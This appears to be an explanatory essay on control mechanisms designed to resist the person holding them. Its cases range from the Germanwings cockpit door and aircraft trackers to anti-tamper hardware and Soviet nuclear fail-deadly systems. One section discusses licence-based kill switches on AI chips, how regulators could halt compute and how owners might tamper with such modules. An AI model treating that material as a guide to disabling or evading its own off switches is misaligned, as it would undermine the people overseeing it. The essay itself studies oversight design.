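On 24 March 2015, the co-pilot of a Germanwings Airbus A320 locked his captain out of the cockpit and flew the aircraft into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The *Final Report* (2016) by the BEA, the French accident investigation agency, explains how the door lock worked. Cabin crew could enter either of two codes on a keypad outside, and the result depended on how the pilot inside used a switch.

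| Code entered outside | Pilot's response | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Normal or emergency | Selects UNLOCK | The door unlocks |
| Normal or emergency | Selects LOCK | The door stays locked and the keypad stops working for five minutes |
| Normal | None | The door stays locked |
| Emergency | None for 15 seconds | The door unlocks for five seconds |

The emergency code for the cockpit door was for reaching a pilot who had passed out. Because a hijacker might force a flight attendant to reveal it, a conscious pilot could refuse entry and renew the five-minute block as often as necessary. This arrangement works when the pilot is unconscious or a hijacker is at the door, but it fails when a conscious pilot is the danger.

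The captain left the cockpit during the cruise. Within half a minute, the co-pilot had changed the autopilot's target altitude from 38,000 feet to 100 feet, the lowest setting. About three and a half minutes later, someone outside the door used the keypad to request entry. The cockpit recorder picked up the one-second buzz of a normal request but no 15-second emergency signal, presumably because the co-pilot had disabled the keypad. It also recorded interphone calls, knocking, a muffled voice asking for the door to be opened and, finally, violent blows. The aircraft hit the mountain just over ten minutes after the co-pilot had changed the target altitude.

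There had been a possible warning that morning on the flight out to Barcelona. While the captain was away from the cockpit for a few minutes, the co-pilot several times selected an altitude of 100 feet and then a normal one again. The aircraft was already descending on instructions from air traffic control, so its path showed nothing unusual. It transmitted the selected altitude to the ground, but French controllers' screens did not yet display it. A controller who had seen it might well have thought it was a mistake.

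According to the BEA, the people who wrote the door rules assumed that the threat would come from outside the cockpit and did not fully consider one from inside. There were precedents, several of them older than the rules. In 1999 a relief co-pilot, alone in the cockpit of an EgyptAir Boeing 767, put it into a descent over the Atlantic. The captain returned and tried to raise the nose, but the co-pilot kept pushing it down, and 217 people died. In November 2013, the captain of a Mozambican airliner, alone after his co-pilot had gone to the toilet, set the autopilot to descend to the ground while someone knocked repeatedly on the door. All 33 people on board died. Three months later, an Ethiopian Airlines co-pilot hijacked his own flight and flew it to Geneva. Everyone on board survived.

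A locked cockpit door has also kept out a dangerous pilot. In 2012 the captain of a JetBlue flight from New York to Las Vegas began talking incoherently about religion, told his first officer that they were not going to Las Vegas, and then left the cockpit. The first officer brought in an off-duty captain to help. When the JetBlue captain ran back and tried to enter his code, passengers restrained him, and the aircraft landed safely in Texas.

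The BEA considered several ways to let a pilot back into the cockpit against the wishes of the person inside, including fingerprint readers and a key that a pilot would take when leaving. It also considered moving the cockpit door behind the toilet, so that pilots could use the toilet without leaving the secure area. The investigators concluded that each option either weakened security or added cost for little security benefit. They judged hijacking to be the greater threat and recommended no change to the door.

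The death tolls give that judgement some support. The September 2001 attacks killed nearly 3,000 people, about twenty times as many as died on the Germanwings flight. If hardened doors prevent even one attack on that scale, they could save more lives than would be lost in a dozen crashes like Germanwings. But nobody knows how many attacks the doors have prevented, and other security measures introduced after 2001 may also have helped.

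Three days after the crash, the European regulator recommended keeping at least two authorised people in the cockpit at all times. If one pilot left, a flight attendant would step in and could open the door in an emergency. Another person's presence might also discourage a suicidal pilot. But the rule also gave more people access to the cockpit, and German unions representing pilots and flight attendants suggested that it could be abolished. The BEA saw potential benefits but wanted airlines to assess the security risks and the training that cabin crew would need.

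### Tracking an aircraft without the crew's help

A device that the crew cannot turn off is easier to justify if it does not fly the aircraft. MH370, a Boeing 777, vanished from radar soon after leaving Kuala Lumpur. Aviation Today's *ICAO makes progress on improving global flight tracking* (2016) reported that ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, announced new tracking rules on the second anniversary of the disappearance and planned to introduce them by 2021.

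According to ICAO's *Guidance on Amendment 48 to Annex 6, Part I*, the distress-tracking requirement has applied since 1 January 2025 to aircraft of more than 27 tonnes that received their first airworthiness certificate on or after 1 January 2024. At least once a minute, an aircraft in distress "shall autonomously transmit information" from which its operator can work out its position. An aircraft as old as the Boeing 777 that disappeared as Malaysia Airlines Flight 370 would still be exempt.

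That sentence requires the tracker to work without the crew, but it does not explicitly forbid an off switch. It refers to an appendix for the technical requirements. A 2020 European proposal used the phrase "robust and automatic means", which does not mention the crew, according to Aviation Week's *ICAO Postpones Distress Tracking Mandate*. However, the crew should not be able to silence the tracker by cutting the aircraft's electrical power. *Autonomous Distress Tracking (ADT)* explains that the equipment on board should keep transmitting for the expected remainder of the flight after a power loss.

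A tracker that transmits when it shouldn't may waste rescuers' time, but it doesn't stop the pilots from flying. The main safety argument for an off switch is that crews need to be able to isolate burning equipment, but designers can reduce the fire risk by giving the tracker a small, well-protected power source. It is harder to decide when the tracker should start transmitting. A system that detects signs of distress may miss a pilot who flies smoothly in the wrong direction, so the rules also require airlines to track their aircraft in normal flight.

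### Taking control for a few seconds

The F-16 fighter has an automatic ground-collision avoidance system that can briefly take control from the pilot. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If the pilot has almost run out of time to avoid the ground, the system rolls the wings level, pulls the nose up and returns control. The pilot can override it with a switch on the control stick. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, so the engineers designed the system to intervene only at the last moment.

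The US Air Force began using the system on its F-16s in 2014 and credits it with saving more than ten pilots. In 2016 a trainee over Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn, and the system pulled the aircraft out of a dive. The evidence for these rescues is unusually good because flight data can show how close the aircraft was to the ground and whether the pilot was responding.

The override only slightly weakens this protection because pilots who have fainted or become disoriented are unlikely to use it, but a pilot who wants to crash could. On the Germanwings flight, an automatic warning to pull up sounded for the last 25 seconds, and the co-pilot ignored it. If the aircraft had pulled up automatically, having to override it might have made him hesitate, but he could still have crashed. A system without an override probably could have saved the passengers. On another flight, however,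 an error in that system's terrain map could force the aircraft to climb while its crew were trying to land.

### Air India flight 171: a critical switch within reach

Leaving a control with the crew is also risky, because someone or something may operate it at the wrong moment. On 12 June 2025 an Air India Boeing 787 crashed 32 seconds after taking off from Ahmedabad for London. According to India TV News' *Pilot error or electronic failure?* (2026), the crash killed 241 of the 242 people on board and 19 on the ground.

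The aircraft has a fuel control switch for each engine, and both moved to the cut-off position shortly after take-off. India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau found that the two engines lost their fuel supply within one second of each other, according to The New Indian Express' *Govt says Boeing found no fault in Dreamliner fuel switch* (2026). There were attempts to restart the engines, but The Week's *One year of Air India tragedy* (2026) reports that the aircraft had already lost too much height.

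Investigators have not published a cause. In June 2026 they repeated that their preliminary report presented facts and was not meant to assign blame (Deccan Chronicle, *AAIB Issues Interim Statement On Ahmedabad Plane Crash Probe*, 2026). On 18 November the government told India's Supreme Court that the investigation was in its final stages (Mohanty, *'Ahmedabad Air India crash probe in final stages'*, 2026). The final report was still not public, and the government asked for another two to three weeks.

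In February 2026 a pilot reported a defect in a fuel switch after flying an Air India 787 from London to Bengaluru. The Indian regulator ordered Boeing to test the switch, including the notches that hold it in position. In July a minister told parliament that the examination had found nothing abnormal, though Boeing was still inspecting the larger control unit that houses the switch. The result is mildly reassuring about the design, but it is not evidence of what happened in the Ahmedabad crash, which involved a different aircraft.

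A pilot has to lift each fuel switch over a notch before moving it, which guards against accidental knocks. Making the switches much harder to move would be dangerous, because pilots need to cut off the fuel quickly if an engine catches fire.

A designer could add a lock that blocks the second fuel switch for a short time after the first has moved, or blocks both switches near the ground. But if both engines fail, the pilots may need to move both switches to cut-off and back to restart the engines, and near the ground they would have only seconds to do it. A lock that used the aircraft's height and the state of its engines could distinguish some of these emergencies from wrongful shutdowns. It still could not distinguish a mistaken pilot from a malicious one, and faulty sensors could cause it to block a pilot who was right to move the switches.

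A cockpit door lock can check a code or whether someone is inside the cockpit, but not what that person intends to do. The JetBlue captain had a code, and the Germanwings co-pilot was a licensed pilot already inside the cockpit. A second person in the cockpit may notice that something is wrong and object, but may not be able to prevent it. When a Royal Air Maroc captain deliberately flew his aircraft into the ground in 1994, his co-pilot was in the cockpit but could not stop him.

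## Hardware that protects itself from whoever holds it

A hijacker has a few hours at most before the aircraft lands or crashes, but someone who has captured a military radio or a drone can study it in a laboratory for months. A locked case only delays them, and an alarm is useless if nobody friendly can hear it. Designers who expect an enemy to capture their equipment must therefore build the protection into the equipment itself.

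### Two captured aircraft

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with a US Navy EP-3 surveillance aircraft about 70 miles from Hainan. The American pilot regained control and landed at a Chinese air base on the island, with 24 people and a great deal of secret equipment on board. The Intercept's *Snowden Documents Reveal Scope of Secrets Exposed to China* (2017) describes the roughly 40 minutes between the collision and the landing, based on an internal report by the Navy and the National Security Agency (NSA). Only one of the crew had ever practised destroying equipment in flight. They threw codebooks and two laptops out of an emergency hatch, tore up papers by hand because they had no shredder, and stamped on other laptops because the aircraft's axe was too blunt.

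Much of the most sensitive equipment survived. The crew broke the screens and controls of the systems that collected signals, but not their processors. The investigators mainly blamed the military for providing neither the training nor the tools to destroy the equipment. According to CBS News' *China 'Likely' Saw U.S. Secrets*, the Navy thought the crew were probably still in shock as they worked, which is a good reason not to rely on people to do it.

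The crew did better with the machines that encrypted the aircraft's communications. They could not destroy the machines, but they wiped their memory. They left 16 cryptographic keys elsewhere on the aircraft, but keys are fairly easy to replace. The military changed all of that day's keys within 15 hours, although one that authenticated GPS data had 250,000 users and took nearly two weeks. The design of an encryption machine is much harder to replace, and the investigators worried more about China learning how Americans built their ciphers than about China reading that day's messages.

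In December 2011, Iran captured a largely intact American RQ-170, a stealth drone the CIA used for spying. Iran said its forces had taken control of the drone electronically, while American officials said they had no sign of hostile fire and that the operators had lost control. The drone had no crew to erase its memory or destroy its equipment, so its secrets depended on whatever protection its designers had built in.

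The public doesn't know how well that protection worked. Iran said in 2012 that it had extracted all the drone's data, but American officials doubted it. In February 2018 Israel shot down an Iranian drone and called it a copy of the RQ-170. The Day's *The drone shot down by Israel was an Iranian copy* reports that outside experts thought it strongly resembled an Iranian model based on the captured aircraft. Iran called the Israeli claim "ridiculous", according to Arab News' *Israel says intercepted Iranian drone was copy of US craft* (2018). Even if Israel was right, a copied shape reveals little about the electronics, because anyone who has an aircraft can measure its outside.

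### What the Pentagon wants from anti-tamper protection

The US Defense Department has had a policy on protecting captured weapons since 1999. Its current directive, *Anti-Tamper (AT)* (2015), defines anti-tamper work as engineering "intended to prevent or delay exploitation" of critical information in American weapons. The department wants to keep others from developing countermeasures, acquiring the technology or altering the system. Delay is enough if, for example, an enemy needs six years to understand a missile's guidance system and the United States replaces it after five.

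The directive also covers weapons the United States sells, and the department presents anti-tamper protection as a way to make such sales possible. A foreign air force that buys an American missile owns it and may fire it, but the protection is meant to keep the buyer from studying or modifying the technology inside. The party locked out may therefore be the rightful owner, as with the farmer whose tractor has a remote lock.

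Protecting everything would cost too much, so the managers of each weapons programme have to choose which technologies to protect. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2008), an audit by Congress's watchdog agency, found that they had little information to guide that choice. One office could classify a technology as critical while another did not, and an enemy would presumably prefer to get it from the less protected weapon. Managers who overestimated the threat could end up with more protection than they needed. An earlier GAO audit found that anti-tamper techniques could raise costs and cause delays, particularly when managers added them to a weapon already in design or production.

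### Detecting an intruder and erasing the keys

GAO gives two examples of anti-tamper techniques: encrypting software, and coating components so that they are hard to take apart without damage. Encryption only works while the key stays secret, because an enemy who finds the key inside the device can read everything. More secure devices therefore erase the key when they detect an intruder, which leaves the encrypted data in place but unreadable.

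Erasing a key is also much faster than erasing the data. Overwriting a terabyte at 500 megabytes a second takes about 33 minutes, which is most of the time the EP-3's crew had. A circuit can clear a typical 32-byte key in a tiny fraction of a second.

The American government's standard for cryptographic equipment, FIPS 140-3, took effect in 2019 and sets four levels of security. The purpose of each level is clearest from its physical requirements, though the levels also cover other things, such as how users identify themselves.

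| Level | Physical protection, in outline |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-quality components, with no special protection |
| 2 | Seals, coatings or locks that show visible signs of tampering |
| 3 | A strong enclosure, and circuits that erase the secret keys if someone opens a cover or door |
| 4 | Sensors that detect penetration of the enclosure from any direction and trigger immediate erasure, plus protection against abnormal temperatures and voltages |

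Level 2 helps only if the owner can inspect the device afterwards, so it would not protect a drone held by Iran. Level 3 is better suited to a locked computer room, where an intruder has limited time. Level 4 is for equipment in unguarded places. A certificate at any level means that a design passed a laboratory's tests, but it doesn't guarantee that the design will resist every future attacker.

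IBM's secure coprocessors are among the best-documented examples of Level 4 protection. The company published the design of one, the 4758, in the late 1990s, after the card had reached the top level of an earlier version of the standard. The 4758 fits inside a larger computer and does sensitive work, such as checking the PINs of bank customers. It has its own processor and memory, inside an enclosure with sensors all around. A battery powers the sensors from the day the card leaves the factory, even while it is in storage.

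If the sensors detect an intrusion, the card erases its secrets and stops working permanently. The card uses one of those secrets, a private key that IBM installs at the factory, to prove that it is genuine and intact. Without that key, a rebuilt card could not provide that proof.

The sensors can also react when nobody is attacking. IBM specified insulated packaging with gel packs for some later models, because a card that got too cold during shipping could destroy its own keys. A dead battery can also destroy the keys. The owner cannot reverse these mistaken shutdowns. If IBM kept a way to restore an erased card, thieves would have a reason to target IBM.

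Owners cope by keeping copies of their keys in a second card. Suppose that each card has a 1% chance per year of wrongly erasing itself, and that a replacement takes a week. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both cards at once is about

2 × 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/52 = 1 in 260,000 per year.

As with spare flight computers, though, a single fault such as a broken cooling system could disable both cards if they are in the same room. Keeping them at separate sites would help, but the owner would have to guard both.

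### Stopping as a defence

Most tamper-resistant hardware is easy to stop. An IBM card resists takeover by shutting itself down, which makes it very hard for an attacker to read its secrets or use it to approve false transactions. But an attacker who only wants to disable the card can damage it.

This suits a cipher machine because a dead one only costs money and interrupts messages, while one in enemy hands may expose every message that its keys protect. Designers of the locks on some nuclear weapons made a similar choice. It would be a terrible choice for a ventilator, because a patient's life depends on the machine running.

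Other devices have to stay on even when the person holding them wants them off. A court may order an offender to wear an electronic ankle tag so that the authorities can check a curfew. If cutting the strap shut the tag down, the wearer could easily escape monitoring, so the tag sends an alert instead. Monitoring staff also investigate if it goes silent. The tag cannot physically prevent its removal for long, and much of its protection comes from the court's power to send the wearer to prison.

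An electricity meter needs similar protection, because it sits in the home of a customer who would pay less if it stopped counting. Utilities put seals on meters, and many modern meters record and report when someone opens the cover, so the utility can send an inspector. Some security software also stays on when an intruder who has got into the computer tries to turn it off, though it has no strap or seal.

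| Device | What the person holding it may want | What the device does |
|---|---|---|
| Cipher machine or bank card processor | To read or use its secrets | Erases them and stops |
| Electronic tag | To go out without anyone knowing | Keeps transmitting and reports the damage |
| Electricity meter | To use power without paying | Keeps counting and reports the opening |

Many smart meters also contain a switch that lets the supplier cut off a customer's electricity remotely. The seals and sensors protect that switch as well as the counter, since a customer who could get inside might keep the power on. In this case, tamper resistance makes it easier for the supplier to shut off the power.

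### AI chips that need a licence to run

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposes doing the same with the chips that train and run AI systems. The United States restricts exports of the most powerful ones to China, but smugglers evade the restrictions. Under the proposal, every high-performance AI chip for data centres would have a security module to check that it had genuine, up-to-date software and, if required, a current operating licence. If either check failed, the module would block the chip from running.

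The manufacturer or a regulator would renew the licence periodically, and could refuse if, for example, the owner had obtained the chip illegally. CNAS expects this to make export controls more precise. A government that can disable a misused chip after its sale may not need to ban sales to a whole country. The licence could also cut off the computing power that an AI system needs, which is why Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes it as "the proposed ultimate kill switch".

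A regulator can stop a chip by letting its licence expire. This works even if someone has taken the chip offline, whereas an order to stop might never reach it.

The disadvantage is that chips also stop if the regulator accidentally fails to renew their licences. Suppose, with invented figures, that each licence lasts 30 days, each chip renews on the last day, and renewal dates are evenly spread. If the licensing service breaks down for three days, 10% of the chips will stop. With seven-day licences, about 43% will stop. But a chip stolen at a random moment would run for an average of 15 more days with the longer licence, and only three and a half with the shorter one.

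If a chip renews its 30-day licence ten days before it expires, the licensing service can fail for more than a week without stopping any chips. A stolen chip would then keep running for an average of 20 days instead of 15, which seems a small drawback. A longer failure, or sabotage, could still stop chips all over the world.

Anyone holding a smuggled chip would have a strong incentive to tamper with the module. If the module erased its keys when it detected tampering, the chip could no longer accept a licence and would stop working. The same response that protects a cipher machine's secrets from an enemy would therefore prevent the chip's owner from disabling the off switch.

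Chips do not yet have strong enough protection for that. According to CNAS, many already contain suitable components, such as those that check software on an iPhone, but manufacturers do not usually design them to withstand a well-resourced attacker who has the hardware. In 2024 it estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to close this gap. Installing enough of the new chips to matter could take about another four years. As an intermediate step, CNAS suggests chips that show permanent evidence of tampering, which would be adequate where inspectors can visit. Level 2 of FIPS 140-3 uses roughly the same idea.

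A later proposal relies less on stopping chips. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, describe a separate "guarantee processor" on each chip that could prove to outsiders what the chip had done and what it would do. Rival countries might then agree to limits on AI that they could not otherwise check. Such agreements would need even better tamper resistance, since a government could have its best laboratories tamper with its own chips.

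### Nvidia's objection

In the summer of 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, over alleged security problems in its H20 chip. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes the regulator's claim that American experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could report their location and be shut down remotely. Nvidia denied it, and its chief security officer, David Reber, gave a fuller reply in a blog post in early August (MLex, *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors*, 2025).

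Reber, in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, argues that Nvidia's chips have no kill switch and should not have one. He calls such switches "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", because a single weakness could let an attacker disable many machines. Nvidia's graphics processors are in medical scanners, air-traffic radar systems, self-driving cars and data centres. He does not object to software that can locate or wipe a lost phone, because the user chooses and controls it. He compares a hardware kill switch, which would be permanent, to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake.

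Reber also recalls the Clipper chip, which the NSA introduced in 1993 to encrypt communications while letting the government recover the keys. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and he argues that its mere existence damaged users' confidence. The precedent is only partly relevant, because Clipper was meant to let officials read messages, not to stop machines. But both schemes require some organisation to guard a secret that would be extremely valuable to a thief.

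CNAS had already addressed some of these concerns. It wants a licence that owners know about, with no back doors or secret monitoring. The licence would apply mainly to data-centre chips, so most scanners and cars would be unaffected. CNAS also recommends paying outsiders to look for flaws before anyone depends on the system. Hardware locks can serve customers too. The security module in iPhones and MacBooks, which CNAS (2024) cites in a follow-up, helps deter theft and keeps out unauthorised software.

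Reber's argument is strongest against the licensing service itself. However openly the service operates, whoever controls it can stop every chip that depends on it, and a thief or a future government might misuse that power. Feldgoise and colleagues point out that an operator can disconnect a single chip or a whole data centre, and that disconnecting a data centre risks more collateral damage. Separate licences for each chip would make it possible to shut down one chip alone, but they could not prevent the shutdown of a whole data centre.

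Nvidia also has a commercial interest. Foreign customers may not want chips that Washington can turn off, and the Chinese summons suggests that even a rumour can cause trouble. Nvidia would therefore probably oppose a licence even if engineers could make it very safe, though its commercial interest does not make Reber's security argument wrong.

### What Congress is considering

American lawmakers have so far pursued a milder measure. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exporters to be able to verify where advanced chips are. An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2025) would give the government a year after enactment to introduce the requirement. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would allow verification by methods including on-site inspections, certificates from American companies that keep control of their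 chips, and electronic checks.

In an electronic check, a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so

greatest possible distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2.

A chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server (300,000 km per second × 0.01 seconds ÷ 2). A slow reply proves little, because the network may be busy. The server must also verify that the right chip replied, so the chip must hold a key that its owner cannot copy. Tamper resistance therefore matters for tracking a chip as well as for stopping it. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) notes that a timing method has been demonstrated on Nvidia's H100 chips.

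The industry has been inconsistent about whether this is practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an interview in which Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia staff had told him that of course they could do it. Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

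Nvidia has since acknowledged the problem the bill addresses. Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*, report that the company's chief executive told senators on 3 December that he believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips into China. He said that Nvidia had developed software called Fleet Intelligence to help verify where chips are. Smugglers presumably would not accept the software, and he said that some customers and countries might not either.

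The bill bars anyone from interpreting it as requiring a kill switch or a geofence, which disables a chip outside a permitted area. A manufacturer could still add either voluntarily. Supporters insist that the bill has nothing to do with kill switches. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes this provision but makes the stronger claim that the bill "explicitly forbids" them.

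Congress had not passed the Chip Security Act by early December 2026. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) reported that senators planned to add it to the annual defence bill, along with two other measures on chip exports and chipmaking equipment. *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (Marketplace, 2026) quotes an advocate of AI safety legislation who put the chance of at least a couple of the measures passing as high as 65%. If the Act passes in its present form, officials may learn that a chip has reached a forbidden buyer, but they will not necessarily be able to turn it off.

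## Nuclear systems built to retaliate after their commanders are dead

A bank's security card can respond to an attack by erasing its keys and shutting down, but a nuclear force that shut down whenever its commanders were killed would give an enemy a good reason to kill them. Nuclear states have therefore planned for retaliation without their leaders. In the most automated, fail-deadly plans, losing the commanders helps trigger the retaliatory attack.

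Soviet leaders began to fear "decapitation", a strike on the leadership, in the late 1970s as NATO prepared to station Pershing II missiles in Europe, the journalist David Hoffman told Daily Kos (2009). Soviet decision-making was so centralised that losing the leaders and the main command post could have prevented any retaliation, according to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in Pavel Podvig's reference book on Russian nuclear forces.

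A decapitation strike may leave nobody with the authority to order retaliation, and anyone who still has it may see no point in using it, since retaliation would kill millions of people without undoing the attack. An enemy that expects survivors to think this way may decide that it can strike safely.

### Gaining by giving up a choice

The American economist Thomas Schelling studied such threats in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), which the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences published to mark his Nobel prize, illustrates his reasoning with two countries that want the same territory. Each can mobilise its army or refrain. In the version below, the numbers are invented, the result for one country, West, comes first, and −100 stands for war.

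| | East mobilises | East refrains |
|---|---|---|
| **West mobilises** | −100, −100 | 3, 1 |
| **West refrains** | 1, 3 | 2, 2 |

Suppose West threatens to mobilise if East does. If East mobilises anyway, West's payoff is −100 if it carries out the threat and 1 if it gives way, so it gives way. East can foresee this, so it mobilises and gets 3.

Now suppose West sets up machinery that will mobilise its army whenever East mobilises, and nobody can cancel it. East gets −100 if it mobilises and 2 if it refrains, so it refrains. West gets 2 instead of 1 because it has given up a choice. The Academy compares this to a general who burns the bridges behind his troops to convince the enemy that they will not retreat.

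The commitment works only if East knows about it. If West keeps the machinery secret, East still expects to get 3 and mobilises. Both countries then get −100, which is worse for West than having no machinery.

Retaliation does not have to be certain, however. If West retaliates with probability *p*, East can expect this from mobilising:

3 × (1 − *p*) − 100 × *p* = 3 − 103*p*.

If *p* is more than 1/103, or about 1%, that is worse than the 2 East gets by refraining. The worse the war would be, the smaller the chance of it needed to deter an attack.

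A terrible war also makes mistakes more harmful. Suppose the machinery always responds to a real mobilisation but has a probability *q* of starting a war when East has done nothing. West's expected payoff is then 2 − 102*q*. If *q* is more than 1/102, again about 1%, this is less than the 1 West would get without the machinery. According to the Academy, Schelling stressed that investing in deterrence can be dangerous if there are false warnings or if one side misjudges what the other wants.

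With these numbers, West would do better to make its response uncertain. If only one alarm in ten led to war, the threat would still easily deter East, and false alarms would start a war a tenth as often. This is an argument for leaving a person in the system, even if nobody knows what that person would do. It depends on East making a similar calculation, which East might not do in a panic.

Schelling also explained how guaranteed retaliation can calm both sides. According to openDemocracy, he imagined two gunmen facing each other in the Wild West. If each is sure he will live long enough to shoot back accurately, neither gains by shooting first, and neither has much reason to fear that the other will.

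### Kahn's Doomsday Machine

In 1960, Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, described an extreme form of automatic retaliation. He imagined spending $10 billion on a device that could destroy all human life, burying it deep underground and connecting it to a computer with sensors all over the United States. If, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the country, the computer would set off the device. Kahn wrote that, coding errors aside, this would seem to be an "ideal" deterrent against a direct attack.

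Herman Kahn did not want anyone to build the Doomsday Machine. He thought a deterrent should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents, and controllable, according to the Hudson Institute, the think tank he helped to found. Nobody can control the Doomsday Machine, because it is as inexorable as a weapon can be. In a passage that Air Force Magazine reprinted as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014), he objects that a failure "kills too many people and kills them too automatically". He would also object to putting leaders in charge of the machine, because a few individuals would then have the power to kill everyone.

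Kahn also considered using such a machine to prevent lesser offences. The United States would publish a list of forbidden acts and blow up the world if the Soviet Union committed one. But the Soviets would rush to build their own machine and publish their own list, and the first rule on each list would probably forbid the other side from having a Doomsday Machine. Because neither side could revoke its commitment, the conflicting rules would guarantee the disaster they were meant to prevent.

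Kahn expected neither superpower to build a machine that would kill everyone, partly because both had too much to lose. Neither did, but the Soviet Union later built a system that could launch its missiles after its leaders were dead.

### How Perimeter works

The system is called Perimeter, or sometimes the Dead Hand. Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer, described it in the *New York Times* after the Cold War. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) is based on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system, and with American officials who confirmed important details.

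Perimeter is normally inactive. In a crisis, the general staff, the highest Soviet military body, would send a message to a protected radio station. The message would contain part of the codes that unlocked the missiles, and it would allow the station to act alone. According to Podvig's book, the country's leader also had to authorise this kind of retaliation in advance.

The system then monitored its communications with the commanders, and its sensors checked for seismic shocks and other effects of nuclear explosions. If the sensors detected explosions and the communications failed, the station could send a launch order to command rockets, which carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. The rockets would fly over the Soviet missile fields for 20 to 50 minutes, broadcasting the order and the codes to every surviving missile. Missiles in silos could launch without help from their crews.

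On 13 November 1984 the Soviets tested this chain. Blair reports that the general staff sent the activating message from a simulated war room in Leningrad to a radio station near Moscow. The station ordered a command rocket to launch from Kapustin Yar, in southern Russia. The rocket flew within radio range of Kazakhstan and relayed the order to an SS-18 missile, which flew from its silo to a test area in Kamchatka, on the Pacific coast. American intelligence tracked the two launches, 40 minutes apart, but the test seemed unremarkable at the time. The test showed that the relay worked, but not who would have made the decision in a war.

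Perimeter went on duty in 1985 according to Hoffman, or 1986 according to the Russian defence ministry. *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (Thompson, 2009) explains how it would stand down after a false alarm. If the sensors picked up an apparent explosion but the line to the general staff still worked, the system would wait, probably for between 15 minutes and an hour. If it detected no more signs of attack, it would shut down, because commanders who were still alive could order any retaliation themselves.

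Under an earlier, more dangerous Soviet plan, once someone had activated the system, it would have launched the command rockets automatically unless it received an order to stop within a set time. The planners wanted to guarantee retaliation while keeping a way to cancel it. According to Podvig's book, they rejected the idea because the order to stop might not work. A broken connection could have started a nuclear war under this plan, whereas an AI chip only stops working when its licence lapses.

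### Would a person decide?

Blair and Valery Yarynich, the Soviet colonel who helped perfect Perimeter, gave different impressions of how much the system relied on people. In 1993 Blair wrote that a small team had to carry out "certain mechanical procedures" and that everything else was "totally automated". Yarynich told Thompson that the people in the bunker could launch the missiles, and stressed the word "can". He said the high command had rejected several earlier designs that needed no human involvement.

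Hoffman's account is closer to Yarynich's. As The Independent's *The Dead Hand by David E Hoffman* summarises it, Soviet leaders considered letting computers order the retaliation but chose Perimeter instead, which relied on fairly junior officers underground. Hoffman doubted that those officers would refuse to launch. Beudot, in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, quotes his view that crews, "if well drilled, would naturally push the button". Yarynich thought they might not, since there would be little point once half the world was in ruins. When Thompson asked Yarynich what he would do himself, he said he did not know.

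Mikhail Timoshenko, a retired Russian colonel, has written that Perimeter assessed the situation and made decisions independently. Russian Defense Policy's *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?*, a blog post that relays his article, does not explain how he knew. He also wrote that Russia took the system off duty in 1995, but later statements by Russian commanders contradict this.

Most of the evidence suggests that Perimeter required a human decision. Yarynich, who worked on the system, said it did, and Podvig's book also finds that the fully automatic version never entered service. These accounts are not entirely independent, because the book draws on publications by Yarynich and Blair. Yarynich was proud of Perimeter and may have wanted people to think it was safe.

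The two descriptions may be compatible. Officers ordered to launch when certain lights came on would be following a mechanical procedure, but they could still refuse. They would have had little information to base a refusal on. Barrett, in *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, a RAND paper on accidental nuclear war, points out that an operator would know little beyond what the system reported about explosions and lost communications.

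Nobody disputes that Perimeter could bypass the crews at the missile sites. Beudot reports that in earlier exercises, many Soviet officers had tried to call headquarters to check that a launch order was genuine. Perimeter removed the delay these calls caused and the chance that an officer would discover a mistake.

### A system to restrain its own leaders

Yarynich and a former Soviet space official, Alexander Zheleznyakov, told Thompson that Perimeter's main purpose was to stop Soviet leaders from firing too early. After the first Pershing II missiles arrived in West Germany in late 1983, Soviet planners assumed they would have only 10 to 15 minutes between detecting an attack and being hit. A leader with an ambiguous warning might have to fire at once or lose the chance. With Perimeter switched on, the leader could wait. If the warning was false, nothing would explode, and if it was real,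 the surviving missiles could still retaliate.

Soviet leaders may well have welcomed this. A Soviet general recalled, according to History News Network, that Leonid Brezhnev trembled when asked to press a launch button in an exercise, and asked his defence minister to confirm that it was only an exercise.

The theory would also explain why the Soviets kept Perimeter secret. A secret system cannot deter an enemy, but it can reassure the people who know about it. George Shultz, the American secretary of state for most of the 1980s, told Thompson that he had never heard of it, and neither had the chief Soviet arms negotiator. But the Soviet military kept almost everything secret, and it worried that the Americans might find a way to disable the system. Yarynich thought the secrecy was "utter stupidity", according to Hoffman's obituary of him in West Hawaii Today (2012).

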